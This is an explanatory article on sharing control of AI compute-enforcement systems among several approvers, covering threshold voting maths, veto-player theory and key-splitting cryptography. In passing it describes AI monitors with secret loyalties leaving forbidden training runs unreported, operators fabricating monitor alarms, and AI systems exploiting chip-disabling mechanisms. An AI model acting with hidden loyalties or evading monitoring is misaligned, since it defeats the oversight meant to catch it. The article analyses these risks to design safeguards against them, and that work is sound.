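# Multi-party control over AI enforcement systems

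## What an AI enforcement system does and why control of it might be shared

Several proposals for limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on controlling compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train large models. States or companies would agree on limits, and some organisation would monitor the chips and act when a developer broke those limits. An *enforcement system* consists of the people, AI systems and hardware that detect violations of limits on AI development and act on them. A large data centre produces more records than human inspectors could read, so an enforcement system would probably rely heavily on *AI monitors*, AI systems that watch compute use or AI development and report suspected violations. Whoever controls an enforcement system can halt other people's AI work, so some proposals divide control among several *approvers*,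 the persons, organisations or states whose consent counts towards authorising an action.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes one regime that would need an enforcement system. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories produce them, and let other states verify all of this. Running existing models would stay legal, as would some small or narrow training runs. Monitoring would therefore have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work on the same kind of chip, and work could be misclassified by mistake or on purpose.

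*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an agreement of this sort into three parts: rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking and inspections. Shared control mainly concerns the institution, which some of the technical literature leaves out. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only the mechanisms, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on detecting covert violations and excludes enforcement.

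### One case in four stages

In a hypothetical case, states have agreed on a compute limit, and a company has declared that it is using a hall of 20,000 chips to serve existing models to customers.

1. **Flag.** An AI monitor picks up traffic between the chips that resembles one large training run, and reports a suspected violation.
2. **Finding.** Someone decides whether the suspicion is correct. The company replies that the traffic comes from a permitted job, and inspectors ask for its logs.
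3. **Authorisation.** Someone chooses a response and approves it. The mildest is a demand for an on-site inspection. A harsher one is to refuse the next *operating licence*, a signed, time-limited permission without which a chip slows down or stops. The harshest is an order that disables the chips at once.
4. **Execution.** The inspectors travel, the licence lapses, or the chips receive the order and obey it.

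Nuclear inspection already separates some of these decisions. The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a state's non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council, which decides how to respond. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) outlines a similar AI body. Mechanisms on the chips would certify compliance, auditors would examine contested cases, and a separate enforcement body would handle serious or repeated violations. States might then impose export controls or cut the offender off from shared compute.

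Automation can combine the stages. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that verify compliance and could optionally enforce rules automatically. In the invented case, the chips would detect the forbidden run and stop it without a meeting in between. People would still have made the decision, but earlier, when they wrote the *ruleset*, the firmware rules that determine which computations the chip will run. Anyone who wanted to capture such a system would therefore target the ruleset.

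States could share control at any of the four stages. They could operate separate monitors, seat a mixed panel to make findings, vote on the response, or split a cryptographic key so that no single holder can send the disabling order. A split key on its own protects rather little. If five states each hold part of the key but one of them supplies and maintains the only monitor, that state can tune the monitor to ignore its own companies' training runs, and the other four will never receive those cases to vote on. It can also fabricate an alarm against a rival, with matching logs. The other four may then sign in good faith, but their agreement is no evidence that the alarm was genuine.

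A single party can also take control at the middle stages. A government that appoints the whole inspection panel controls the findings, and an official who decides which responses come to a vote can exclude the effective ones. Sharing control of every stage except the last also fails, because a single operator who controls that stage can ignore the vote.

### The argument from concentrated power

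The best-developed reason for sharing control comes from work on coups. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, whose reluctance to follow unlawful orders has historically limited what a leader could do. Once AI systems can do that work, the limit disappears if those systems obey one person or a small group, because the leader no longer has to persuade anyone.

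Enforcing a compute limit is a small-scale example of how AI can reduce the number of people needed for enforcement. Shutting down a company's data centre by traditional means takes investigators, lawyers, a judge, police officers and technicians. Any of them might refuse, or talk to a journalist, if the order were plainly aimed at a critic of the government. If one AI system monitored compute use, another drafted the finding, and a remote command disabled the chips, almost none of these people would be needed. A handful of officials or executives could then punish a rival and gain a lead in AI by disabling the rival's chips and leaving their own running.

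Forethought describes two further dangers that also apply to AI enforcement systems. The first is selective enforcement. Governments often hold legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them fully against political opponents. Each action might be lawful on its own, so an approver who reviews cases one at a time could miss the pattern. The second is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Forethought judged in 2025 that inserting such a loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult, but expected it to become much easier as AI took over AI research. Forethought is mainly concerned with military systems that pass their security tests and later join a coup. A disloyal AI monitor would have a simpler task, because it would only have to leave certain training runs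 unreported, which would look the same from outside as compliance.

Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. It proposes that orders pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or require approval from several high-ranking ones, possibly with judicial vetoes. Applying the same rule to an AI enforcement system would again give a few people the chance to refuse an order.

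The weak point of shared control is the small number of approvers. Five approvers are a weaker check than the hundreds of employees they replace, and a leader who appoints all five has not shared control. Formally independent approvers can also depend on the same source of advice. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack an AI adviser that most of a country's military personnel use, and mislead them all at once. Designers could instead, or as well, train the AI systems themselves to refuse unlawful orders. Forethought also recommends this, but notes that people may hesitate to trust an AI system's judgement where the law is unclear.

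The argument is also conditional, because Forethought's risk factors assume AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, able to replace soldiers and officials outright. An enforcement system meets this condition sooner, since reading logs and sending a signed command require much less capability than replacing an army. The case for sharing control is therefore stronger where enforcement works by remote command than where someone still has to go to the site in person.

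### Wrongful action and missed action

An enforcement system can fail in two ways. A *wrongful action* is enforcement that is authorised through error or abuse when it should not be, such as an order to shut down the hall of 20,000 chips when it really was serving customers. A *missed action* is justified enforcement that is not authorised or comes too late. This would happen if the company was training a forbidden model and the approvers refused to act or were still arguing when the run finished.

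Wrongful actions and missed actions can both do great harm. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that malicious actors, or AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, could exploit a mechanism for disabling chips remotely. They expect such an attack to cause substantial financial losses and, in some scenarios, endanger human life. As for missed actions, Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few. The files of the largest openly available models come to about one terabyte, which is easy to copy, and no state could readily prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett classes the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The approvers therefore have to decide before the training run ends, since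 even a correct decision after that is a missed action.

An operator can usually switch a disabled chip back on, so wrongful action seems the less serious mistake if only the hardware is considered. That no longer holds if the action is one step in a seizure of power. Forethought thinks the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could stay in office indefinitely, and they would have little reason to correct the error.

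Requiring more approvers to consent makes wrongful action harder, but it also creates more opportunities for refusal and delay. The size of each effect depends on how many consents the rule demands. Sharing control of the first stage can instead make missed action less likely, if several independent monitors can each raise a flag. Refusal and delay become a problem at authorisation, especially where one approver is a *veto player*, able to block an action alone. If the state that hosts the suspected company holds a veto, it can shield its own developers while the system restrains everyone else's. The central question about shared control is whether reducing wrongful action increases missed action so much that the limits stop working.

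### From shared passwords to votes over training runs

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda by Critch and Krueger (2020), contains an early version of the idea. It describes "existential safety systems", organisational units of people, automated tools or both that exist to protect the global public. One example is a system involved in issuing shutdown commands to other powerful automated systems. Critch and Krueger expected that fear of misuse would create strong pressure for geopolitically diverse representation in governing such a system. They also recognised that the parties might fail to agree on who governs it and so never build it, which would be a missed action, in the terms above, before any case had come up.

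Their technical suggestion was "shareable execution control", which gives each stakeholder control over some aspect of how a system runs. The simplest example is a program that will not start until several users have entered their passwords. They imagined two institutes, each worried about the risks the other might take, giving each other partial control over their use of AI. They noted that the arrangement is worthwhile only if the partners do not shut their parts down so often that the system becomes useless. They left open who should be able to order a full shutdown. Some systems might require every overseer's consent, while others might let any single overseer stop them.

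Sastry and colleagues applied the idea to AI chips. In their scheme, the chips begin a large workload only when all the designated parties have cryptographically signed it, which gives those parties "votes" and "vetoes" over risky training runs. Government regulators, independent auditors or an international body might hold these rights. They cite the precedent of the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that requires several authorised people to open it. They call the proposal speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. They also warn that a veto over technical advances gives its holders enormous power, and that the holders must learn enough about a training run to judge its risk, although some of the details may be commercial secrets.

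Neither proposal transfers directly to an enforcement system, because refusing consent has the opposite effect there. Sastry and colleagues ask approvers to consent to the *training run*, so the run does not start if they disagree. If approvers must instead consent to the *response*, disagreement lets a suspected run continue. Critch and Krueger's second shutdown rule has the same problem. Letting any one overseer stop an ordinary AI system is cautious, but letting any one party stop an enforcement system allows that party to end enforcement for everyone. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the *default*, meaning what happens if the approvers do not reach a decision. Operating licences can make restraint the default again, since chips that need a jointly signed renewal will slow down or stop if the signatories disagree.

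### The position in December 2026

No international body appears to have the power to stop a training run or disable chips on the joint authority of several states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) finds that international compute-governance proposals are at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, and that the chip mechanisms they depend on do not yet exist in a suitable form. Two political commitments from the autumn come closest, but neither creates such a power.

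President Donald Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor the models, an internal team checks the controls, an external auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

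According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Of the four stages, the accord divides flagging and finding among several groups, one of them from outside the company, but leaves authorisation with the company. An auditor who discovers a dangerous training run can report it to the board committee, but the accord gives auditors, rival companies and governments no new power to order a halt.

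The other commitment is still only an aim. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: AI does what people want and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The power to "step in", part of the first guardrail, is the closest to enforcement, but the Prime Minister's Office does not specify who would exercise it or whose consent they would need.

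## How many approvals to require

Decisions shared among several approvers usually follow a *k-of-n threshold*, a rule that at least k of the n approvers must consent to an action. With five approvers, 3-of-5 is a simple majority and 5-of-5 is unanimity. Each additional required approval reduces wrongful action but increases missed action, and basic probability theory can be used to calculate the size of both effects.

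### The binomial formula

Assume for now that every approver consents to a given kind of request with the same probability p, and that they decide independently of one another. The probability that the request passes is then

P(n, k, p) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = k, k + 1, …, n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i approvers out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly i of them consent, and the sum covers every count that meets the threshold.

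Suppose each of five approvers backs a justified action with probability 0.9 and an unjustified one with probability 0.1. Under a 4-of-5 rule, exactly four back a justified action with probability 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.328, and all five do with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.590, so a justified action passes 91.9% of the time. The other entries in the first two rows below are calculated the same way.

| | 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 | 5-of-5 |
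|---|---|---|---|
| Justified action passes | 99.1% | 91.9% | 59.0% |
| Unjustified action passes | 0.86% | 0.046% | 0.001% |
| Justified action passes, one approver always refuses | 94.8% | 65.6% | 0% |
| Justified action passes, two approvers always refuse | 72.9% | 0% | 0% |

Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 cuts wrongful actions by a factor of about 19 and makes missed actions between nine and ten times as common. Moving from 4-of-5 to unanimity is a much worse trade-off, because it stops fewer than five more of every 10,000 unjustified actions and blocks another 33 of every 100 justified ones.

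The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how often each could occur. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, combine these in a single number, κ, which is the ratio of unjustified to justified requests multiplied by the harm of a wrongful action relative to that of a missed one. The best threshold, k, minimises the chance of missing a justified action plus κ times the chance of passing an unjustified one. With the probabilities above, 3-of-5 is best when κ is between 1/9 and 9, 4-of-5 when it is between 9 and 729, and unanimity only when it is above 729.

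The threshold should depend on how often requests are unjustified as well as on how harmful each kind of mistake is, though people who think about abuse tend to forget the frequencies. Suppose an AI monitor's flags lead to 1,000 requests for action, of which 900 are unjustified. At 3-of-5, the approvers authorise about eight wrongful actions and miss about one violation. At 4-of-5, they authorise fewer than one wrongful action and miss about eight violations. The total number of mistakes is the same at both thresholds because κ is exactly 9 if both kinds are equally harmful. An unreliable monitor is therefore a reason for a stricter threshold, even for someone with no particular fear of coups. Someone who shares Forethought's fear of a permanent seizure of power would set κ higher still, while Barnett's view that a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to undo is a reason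 to set it lower.

### An approver who always refuses

In the first two rows of the table, approvers refuse only out of honest, sometimes mistaken, judgement. If one of the five is instead an ally of the accused who always refuses, a 3-of-5 rule requires consent from three of the other four, and a justified action still passes 94.8% of the time. A 4-of-5 rule requires consent from all four, and the figure drops to 65.6%. Under a 5-of-5 rule, nothing passes.

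The *blocking group* is the smallest set of approvers that can prevent an action by refusing. Under a k-of-n rule where each approver has one vote, its size is n−k+1, because that many refusals leave at most k−1 possible consents. Three approvers can block a 3-of-5 rule, two can block 4-of-5, and one can block 5-of-5, so every approver in a 5-of-5 rule has a veto. A dual key, like the one for air strikes in Bosnia, is a 2-of-2 rule and also gives each holder a veto. If approvers have weighted votes, the calculation counts votes instead of approvers.

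With two permanent refusers, a 3-of-5 rule approves justified actions 72.9% of the time, and a 4-of-5 rule never approves them. With one refuser, 4-of-5 is better than 3-of-5 only when κ exceeds 81, compared with 9 when there are no refusers. Anyone who expects a refuser should therefore choose a lower threshold than the first two rows suggest.

Capture can also work against the accused, since a rival might consent to every action against it, however weak the evidence. With one such approver, the chance of an unjustified action passing rises to 5.2% at 3-of-5, 0.37% at 4-of-5 and 0.01% at 5-of-5. With two, it rises to 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1%. A 3-of-5 rule is equally exposed to two determined friends and two determined enemies of the accused. Stricter rules protect the accused better from its enemies but make it easier for its friends to block justified action.

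Designers of blockchain networks face the same choice. Rollups are networks that process transactions outside the main chain and rely on an automated proof system to show that the results are correct. A security council can override the proofs. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) compared a council that requires approval from 4 of its 7 members with one that requires 6 of 8. He gave each member a 10% chance of "breaking", which means both signing wrong decisions and failing to sign right ones. Enough members of the 4-of-7 council break to force a wrong decision 0.27% of the time. For the 6-of-8 council that figure is 0.0023%, but three broken members are enough to stop it from acting, which happens 3.8% of the time.

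Buterin nonetheless prefers 6-of-8 to 4-of-7, but his reason applies poorly to AI enforcement. The 6-of-8 council is a backup, so its failure to act does damage only if the proof system has also failed, and the 3.8% chance of inaction is multiplied by another small probability. Approvers who must authorise every enforcement action are not a backup, so their failure to act does damage on its own. Buterin's remedy for slow councils transfers more easily. He proposes letting any single member delay withdrawals by a week or two, which gives the others time to collect six signatures.

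### Approvers who share the same bad information

The formula assumes that approvers err independently. Suppose instead that whoever runs the only AI monitor fabricates logs that convince every approver in 5% of unjustified cases, and that the approvers judge the remaining cases independently as before. Unjustified actions then pass 5.8% of the time at 3-of-5 and 5.0% at both 4-of-5 and 5-of-5. Unanimity still blocks 41% of justified actions, but it lowers the rate at which unjustified actions pass by less than one percentage point compared with 3-of-5.

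Li and Hai model the general case by splitting each voter's judgement into a part that all voters share and a part specific to the individual. The correlation ρ sets the weight of the shared part. As ρ approaches 1, every threshold behaves like a single voter. In the running example, justified actions would pass 90% of the time and unjustified ones 10%, whether the rule was 3-of-5 or 5-of-5. At lower correlations a majority vote does help, but as the committee grows, its error rate falls only to Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is one voter's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6, this limit is 4.9%, about half a single approver's error rate.

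A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for AI voters. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review, and found average correlations of about 0.58 to 0.60 between openly available models from different families. Repeated runs of the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, so an enforcement system that polled one AI monitor five times would gain almost nothing over polling it once.

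Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as a number of effective votes. For n voters whose errors have an average pairwise correlation r, this number is n / (1 + (n−1)r). Nine language models from seven families, judging whether one sentence follows from another, had an average correlation of 0.391, making them worth 2.18 independent votes. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, while those of equally accurate independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time. Five such models would be worth about two votes. Judging sentences is very different from reviewing data-centre logs, and human officials' errors may be less correlated than those of language models, but officials who all read the same AI-written summary would lose much of that advantage.

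Adding voters is a poor remedy. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters concentrate no better than about ten independent ones. It also shows that the floor appears when some circumstances make the whole committee more likely to be wrong than right. Fabricated logs are such a circumstance. If shared influences only add noise, the majority still converges on the truth as voters are added, but more slowly. Li and Hai show that a unanimous yes can be weaker evidence than a divided vote if approvers err together more often in unjustified cases than in justified ones.

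### Delay

Higher thresholds also take longer to meet. Suppose that approvers reply independently and that each reply time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one day, so that an approver who has not yet answered is no more likely to answer in the next hour than at the start. With five replies outstanding, the first comes after 1/5 of a day on average. Four are then outstanding, and the next takes another 1/4 of a day. The average wait for the k-th reply is

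1/n + 1/(n−1) + … + 1/(n−k+1) days.

If everyone consents, the third of five approvals arrives after 0.78 days, the fourth after 1.28 and the fifth a full day later, after 2.28. If one approver never replies, the third approval takes 1.08 days and the fourth 2.08.

When there is a deadline, an action can fail because approvers disagree or because they respond too late. Each approver consents to a justified action within t days with probability 0.9 × (1 − e⁻ᵗ). By the binomial formula, a justified action then passes within one day 63% of the time at 3-of-5, 29% at 4-of-5 and 6% at 5-of-5. Within three days, the figures are 98%, 84% and 46%. Three days may be soon enough if the monitor has flagged a training run in its first week, but far too long if the developer is about to copy the finished model elsewhere.

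Real reply times are probably less convenient than this. Public holidays and crises delay several governments at once, and complicated cases slow everyone down. An approver can also stall on purpose, and for some time nobody else can tell this from ordinary slowness.

### Permitting and forbidding

If an action requires approval from k of n approvers, any n−k+1 of them can block it. Whether a high threshold prevents abuse or causes deadlock therefore depends on which action requires approval.

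For AI chips, designers can require signatures either on an order to disable the chips or on the operating licence that keeps them running. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a licence signed by any one of several major states could be enough. Under this 1-of-n rule, all of those states would have to withhold their signatures to disable anyone's chips, so enforcement would require consensus. With five states, the thresholds for licensing and disabling correspond as follows.

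| Signatures on a disabling order | Signatures on an operating licence | Who can stop the chips | Who can keep them running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | all five together | any one |
| 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | any four | any two |
| 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | any three | any three |
| 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | any two | any four |
| 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | any one | all five together |

The two designs in each row give the same states the same power if every state votes, but they differ when a state doesn't answer. Suppose that two of five states want the chips stopped, two want them to run, and the fifth does not answer. Neither side has three signatures, so the chips keep running if stopping them requires a 3-of-5 disabling order, and stop if running them requires a 3-of-5 licence.

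In their proposal for updating the ruleset in chip firmware, Aarne and Petrie describe the benefits and drawbacks of requiring unanimous approval. If every approver must sign a new rule, no group can write rules for its own political ends. But the most risk-tolerant approver then decides how much risk the whole system accepts, and adding approvers tends to bring in someone even more tolerant. If the old rules also expire, one approver can shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign anything. Aarne and Petrie would allow a majority to extend the existing rules, which prevents any one approver from "holding the entire system hostage". They also say that when k of n approvers must sign, a state needs n−k votes to block a new rule, but this is one too few. If four of five must sign, a single refusal still leaves the four signatures required.

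Stricter thresholds make it harder for a group to act. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) measures a group's ability to act by counting how many of the possible vote combinations would pass a proposal. Five approvers can vote yes or no in 32 ways. Sixteen of these satisfy a 3-of-5 rule, six satisfy 4-of-5 and one satisfies 5-of-5. Coleman found that the original United Nations Security Council was nearly immobilised. Its 11 members needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, for any substantive decision. Only 57 of the 2,048 combinations satisfy that rule, whereas 562 would satisfy a plain 7-of-11 rule.

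### The cost of being overruled and the cost of deciding

Buchanan and Tullock (1962) give a general economic account of this choice in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. They consider a person who has to choose a voting rule before knowing which questions will come up. *External costs*, the harms that others' decisions impose on the person, fall as more people must agree, and reach zero at unanimity because nobody consents to being harmed. *Decision-making costs*, the time and effort of reaching agreement, rise as more people must agree. The best rule requires the number of approvals that minimizes the sum of these costs.

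In an enforcement system, external costs are mostly wrongful actions. Decision-making costs include delay and haggling. They also include missed actions, because Buchanan and Tullock count the value of agreements that the group never reaches. A later chapter of the book, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, concludes that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if decision-making costs were the only ones. Coup plotters could use the same argument to justify one-person control of an AI enforcement system, but it leaves out external costs.

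In this account, the best threshold can fall anywhere and depends on the subject, so nothing favours a simple majority. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away a person's property or basic rights, but to accept far less for routine public services. By that reasoning, an enforcement system should have several thresholds. Two approvers out of five might be enough to send inspectors, since a mistaken inspection would annoy the company for a few days, while an order to disable 20,000 chips might need four.

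An approval threshold that is too low or too high can make collective action worse than none. If too few members must agree, members fear abuse more than the original problem. If the threshold is too high, the effort of bargaining cancels out the gains. A state deciding whether to join an agreement on AI limits would ask whether the threshold avoids both problems, and states with different fears may have no acceptable range in common.

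The account works when people cannot predict whether they will be on the winning or the losing side. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that it has little relevance where lasting divisions produce predictable coalitions and one side starts with a clear advantage. States with many large data centres already know that most enforcement will concern their own companies, so they will want a high threshold, whether or not it minimises the total cost. States with none will want a low threshold for the opposite reason. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to bargain for an effective veto.

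### The distance between veto players

The approvers' preferences matter as much as their number, a point central to the political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of veto players. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) measures the room for policy change by the size of the *winset*, the set of outcomes that all the veto players, whether individuals or groups, prefer to the status quo. Only small changes are possible when the winset is small, and none when it is empty. The winset shrinks as the number of veto players grows, as their preferences move further apart, and as the members of each group become more united.

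Suppose the possible responses to a violation lie on a scale from 0, doing nothing, to 10. An on-site inspection is at 1, refusing the next operating licence is at 6, and disabling the chips at once is at 9. Each approver has a favourite point x and prefers responses closer to it, so they will accept any response between 0 and 2x over doing nothing. In this example, there are five approvers, with favourite points of 1, 4, 5, 6 and 8.

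- Under unanimity the approver at 1 sets the limit, so only responses below 2 can pass. The inspection goes ahead and nothing harsher does.
- Under 4-of-5 the approver at 4 becomes decisive, and responses below 8 can pass, including refusal of the licence.
- Under 3-of-5 the limit rises to 10, and the approvers can disable the chips.

If the rule stays unanimous, adding a sixth approver with a favourite point of 3 changes nothing, because any response that satisfies the approver at 1 also satisfies the one at 3. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed". But adding one veto player who wants looser limits on AI, and so prefers doing nothing to every response on the scale, leaves no response that everyone would approve. Ten like-minded governments may therefore act together more readily than two hostile ones. Absorbed players still add delay,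 however, and they can make honest mistakes, which the theory leaves out.

The proposer also has an advantage. Under 4-of-5, a proposer who prefers 4 can get 4 accepted, while one who prefers 8 can get a response just under 8. Tsebelis (2002) notes in *Veto Players* that this advantage shrinks as the winset shrinks, and that it makes no difference who proposes when no change can pass.

Tsebelis offers some evidence from the European Union, where member governments had in practice decided by unanimity under an informal agreement, the Luxembourg compromise. The Single European Act of 1987 brought in qualified majority voting. Hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years. The new rule was hardly the only cause, since governments that agreed to give up their vetoes presumably wanted the market already. Tsebelis also shows that a hidden refuser makes a rule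 stricter. If one of six parties always votes no, a 4-of-6 requirement becomes 4-of-5, just as an ally of the accused turns 3-of-5 into 3-of-4.

Tsebelis treats stability as neither good nor bad in itself. It helps those who like the status quo, but a system must be able to reach a decision when the default is harmful, as it is when a forbidden training run continues because too few parties have approved stopping it.

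### Bargaining, side payments and strategic refusal

Coleman warned that an analysis of voting rules does not predict how people will behave under them. The binomial formula has the same limit, because it treats each vote as a coin toss with a fixed bias, while real approvers know the rule and can exploit it.

When approval must be nearly unanimous, members can demand concessions in exchange for their consent. If one member of a 3-of-5 committee makes an outrageous demand, the others can seek approval from someone else. A 5-of-5 committee needs every member, so each voter has what Buchanan and Tullock describe as a monopoly on something the group must have. The rewards then go to the most stubborn member. A state that agrees a training run is dangerous might still refuse to sign until the others promise it chips or access to a permitted model. Aarne and Petrie mention that some would welcome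 this leverage if a weaker group used it to win a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules. Even then, the bargaining does harm if the training run continues in the meantime.

Side payments can help a justified action win approval as well as delay it. Tsebelis excludes cases in which a player accepts a worse policy in return for a specific payoff, but such a payment could persuade the approver at 1 in the example above. The accused's government can also pay approvers. It has to win over n−k+1 of them to block an action, while a plotter has to win over k to obtain an unjustified one. Raising the threshold from 3-of-5 to 5-of-5 therefore reduces the number the government must win over from three to one and raises the plotter's number from three to five.

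Refusals can also spread. Once it is clear that one veto player will refuse, the others gain nothing by offending the accused state, so some who would have consented if their votes had counted may refuse too. Two states that each host a suspected company can also agree to protect each other's company, and under a 4-of-5 rule their two refusals are enough to block action. The formula gives a justified action an 8% chance of meeting two or more refusals, but such an agreement raises that chance to 100% for action against either company.

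## Splitting a cryptographic key among several holders

A k-of-n rule works only if somebody counts the approvals honestly. When the order goes to a machine, the machine can count the approvals itself by checking digital signatures.

A *digital signature* is a number that ties a message to its signer. The signer's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The software then combines the private key with a message, such as "disable the chips in hall 4", to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Nobody should be able to produce a matching signature without the private key.

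If one private key controls an enforcement system, whoever holds or steals it can order any action alone. Methods of dividing this power differ in whether the complete key ever exists in one place.

### Shamir's secret sharing

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret number into n *shares* so that any k of them recover the secret and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. The 2-of-3 version needs only a straight line, because it takes two points to determine a line.

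Suppose the secret is 7. A *dealer*, the person who splits it, picks a random slope, say 4, which gives the line y = 7 + 4x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The dealer gives holder A the height at x = 1 (11), holder B the height at x = 2 (15) and holder C the height at x = 3 (19).

These ordinary numbers leak a little. B's 15 equals the secret plus twice a whole number, so B can tell that the secret is odd. Shamir's method avoids this with arithmetic that wraps round at a prime number, much as a clock wraps round at 12. If the prime is 13, then 15 becomes 2 and 19 becomes 6, and the shares are 11, 2 and 6. Any two holders can still find the secret:

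- A and B see the height go from 11 to 2 in one step. That is a change of −9, which wraps to 4. One step back from 11 is 7.
- A and C see it go from 11 to 6 in two steps, a change of −5, which wraps to 8, or 4 per step. One step back from 11 is again 7.
- B and C see it go from 2 to 6 in one step. Two steps back from 2 is −6, which wraps to 7.

Without another holder's share, B knows only that the line has height 2 at x = 2. Each of the 13 possible secrets fits exactly one line through that point, so B can't rule any out. Real systems use primes with more than 70 digits. For a threshold of three, the dealer draws a parabola instead of a line, and for a threshold of k, a curve whose equation has degree k−1.

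### Signing with a split key

The simplest way to use the shares is to bring k of them together, rebuild the private key and sign the order. The whole key then exists on one computer. Malware on that computer, or the technician who runs it, could copy the key and sign orders from then on without the approvers. The approvers also can't restrict the rebuilt key to the order they approved. If two people meet to authorise an inspection, the key they rebuild can also sign a shutdown.

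Another design gives each approver a separate key pair. The machine stores all n public keys and acts only when k different holders have signed the same message. There is no shared secret to steal, and each signature covers only one order. But anyone who can edit the machine's list of public keys can make themselves an approver.

In a *threshold signature*, each holder uses a share to compute a partial result, and the partial results combine into one ordinary signature, which the machine checks against one ordinary public key. This requires neither a rebuilt key nor a list. The small numbers above show why this is possible. For A and B, the secret is twice A's share minus B's share, since 2 × 11 − 2 = 20, which wraps to 7. Suppose that signing a certain message means multiplying the secret by 5, which gives 35, or 9 after wrapping. A computes 5 × 2 × 11 = 110, which wraps to 6. B computes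 5 × (−2) = −10, which wraps to 3. Adding these results gives the same 9, without either holder telling the other their share.

In this toy version, anyone could divide 9 by 5 to find the key. Real schemes, such as threshold Schnorr signatures, therefore mix a fresh random number into every signature. The holders generate that number jointly as well.

### Creating, refreshing and replacing shares

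A dealer who splits a key has seen all of it and may have kept a copy. *Distributed key generation* removes the dealer. Each holder picks a line and privately sends every other holder one point on it. Everyone then adds up the points they have, including the one on their own line. The totals lie on a new line, and its height at zero is the secret.

| | Height at zero | A's point | B's point | C's point |
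|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's line, 2 + 5x | 2 | 7 | 12 | 4 |
| B's line, 4 + x | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| C's line, 1 + 11x | 1 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 7 | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Refreshing line, 5x | 0 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Refreshed shares | 7 | 3 | 12 | 8 |

The totals are the same shares as before, but this time nobody knows that the secret is 7. A knows only the 2, B only the 4 and C only the 1.

A dishonest holder could send out points that don't lie on one line, leaving the others with inconsistent shares. Holders therefore need to check the points without seeing each other's. Shoup (2025) presents a deliberately simple scheme for doing this. It suits committees of up to about 13 members that create or redistribute keys only occasionally, which would cover a panel of five or ten states.

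Thieves may also collect shares one at a time over several years. To guard against this, holders can *refresh* their shares by adding points from a random line that starts at zero, as in the last two rows of the table. This changes the shares but not the secret. A thief who stole A's old share, 11, and later B's new one, 12, would calculate 2 × 11 − 12 = 10 instead of 7. The thief has to steal two shares from the same period. This only works if every holder deletes the old share, because any two old shares still give 7.

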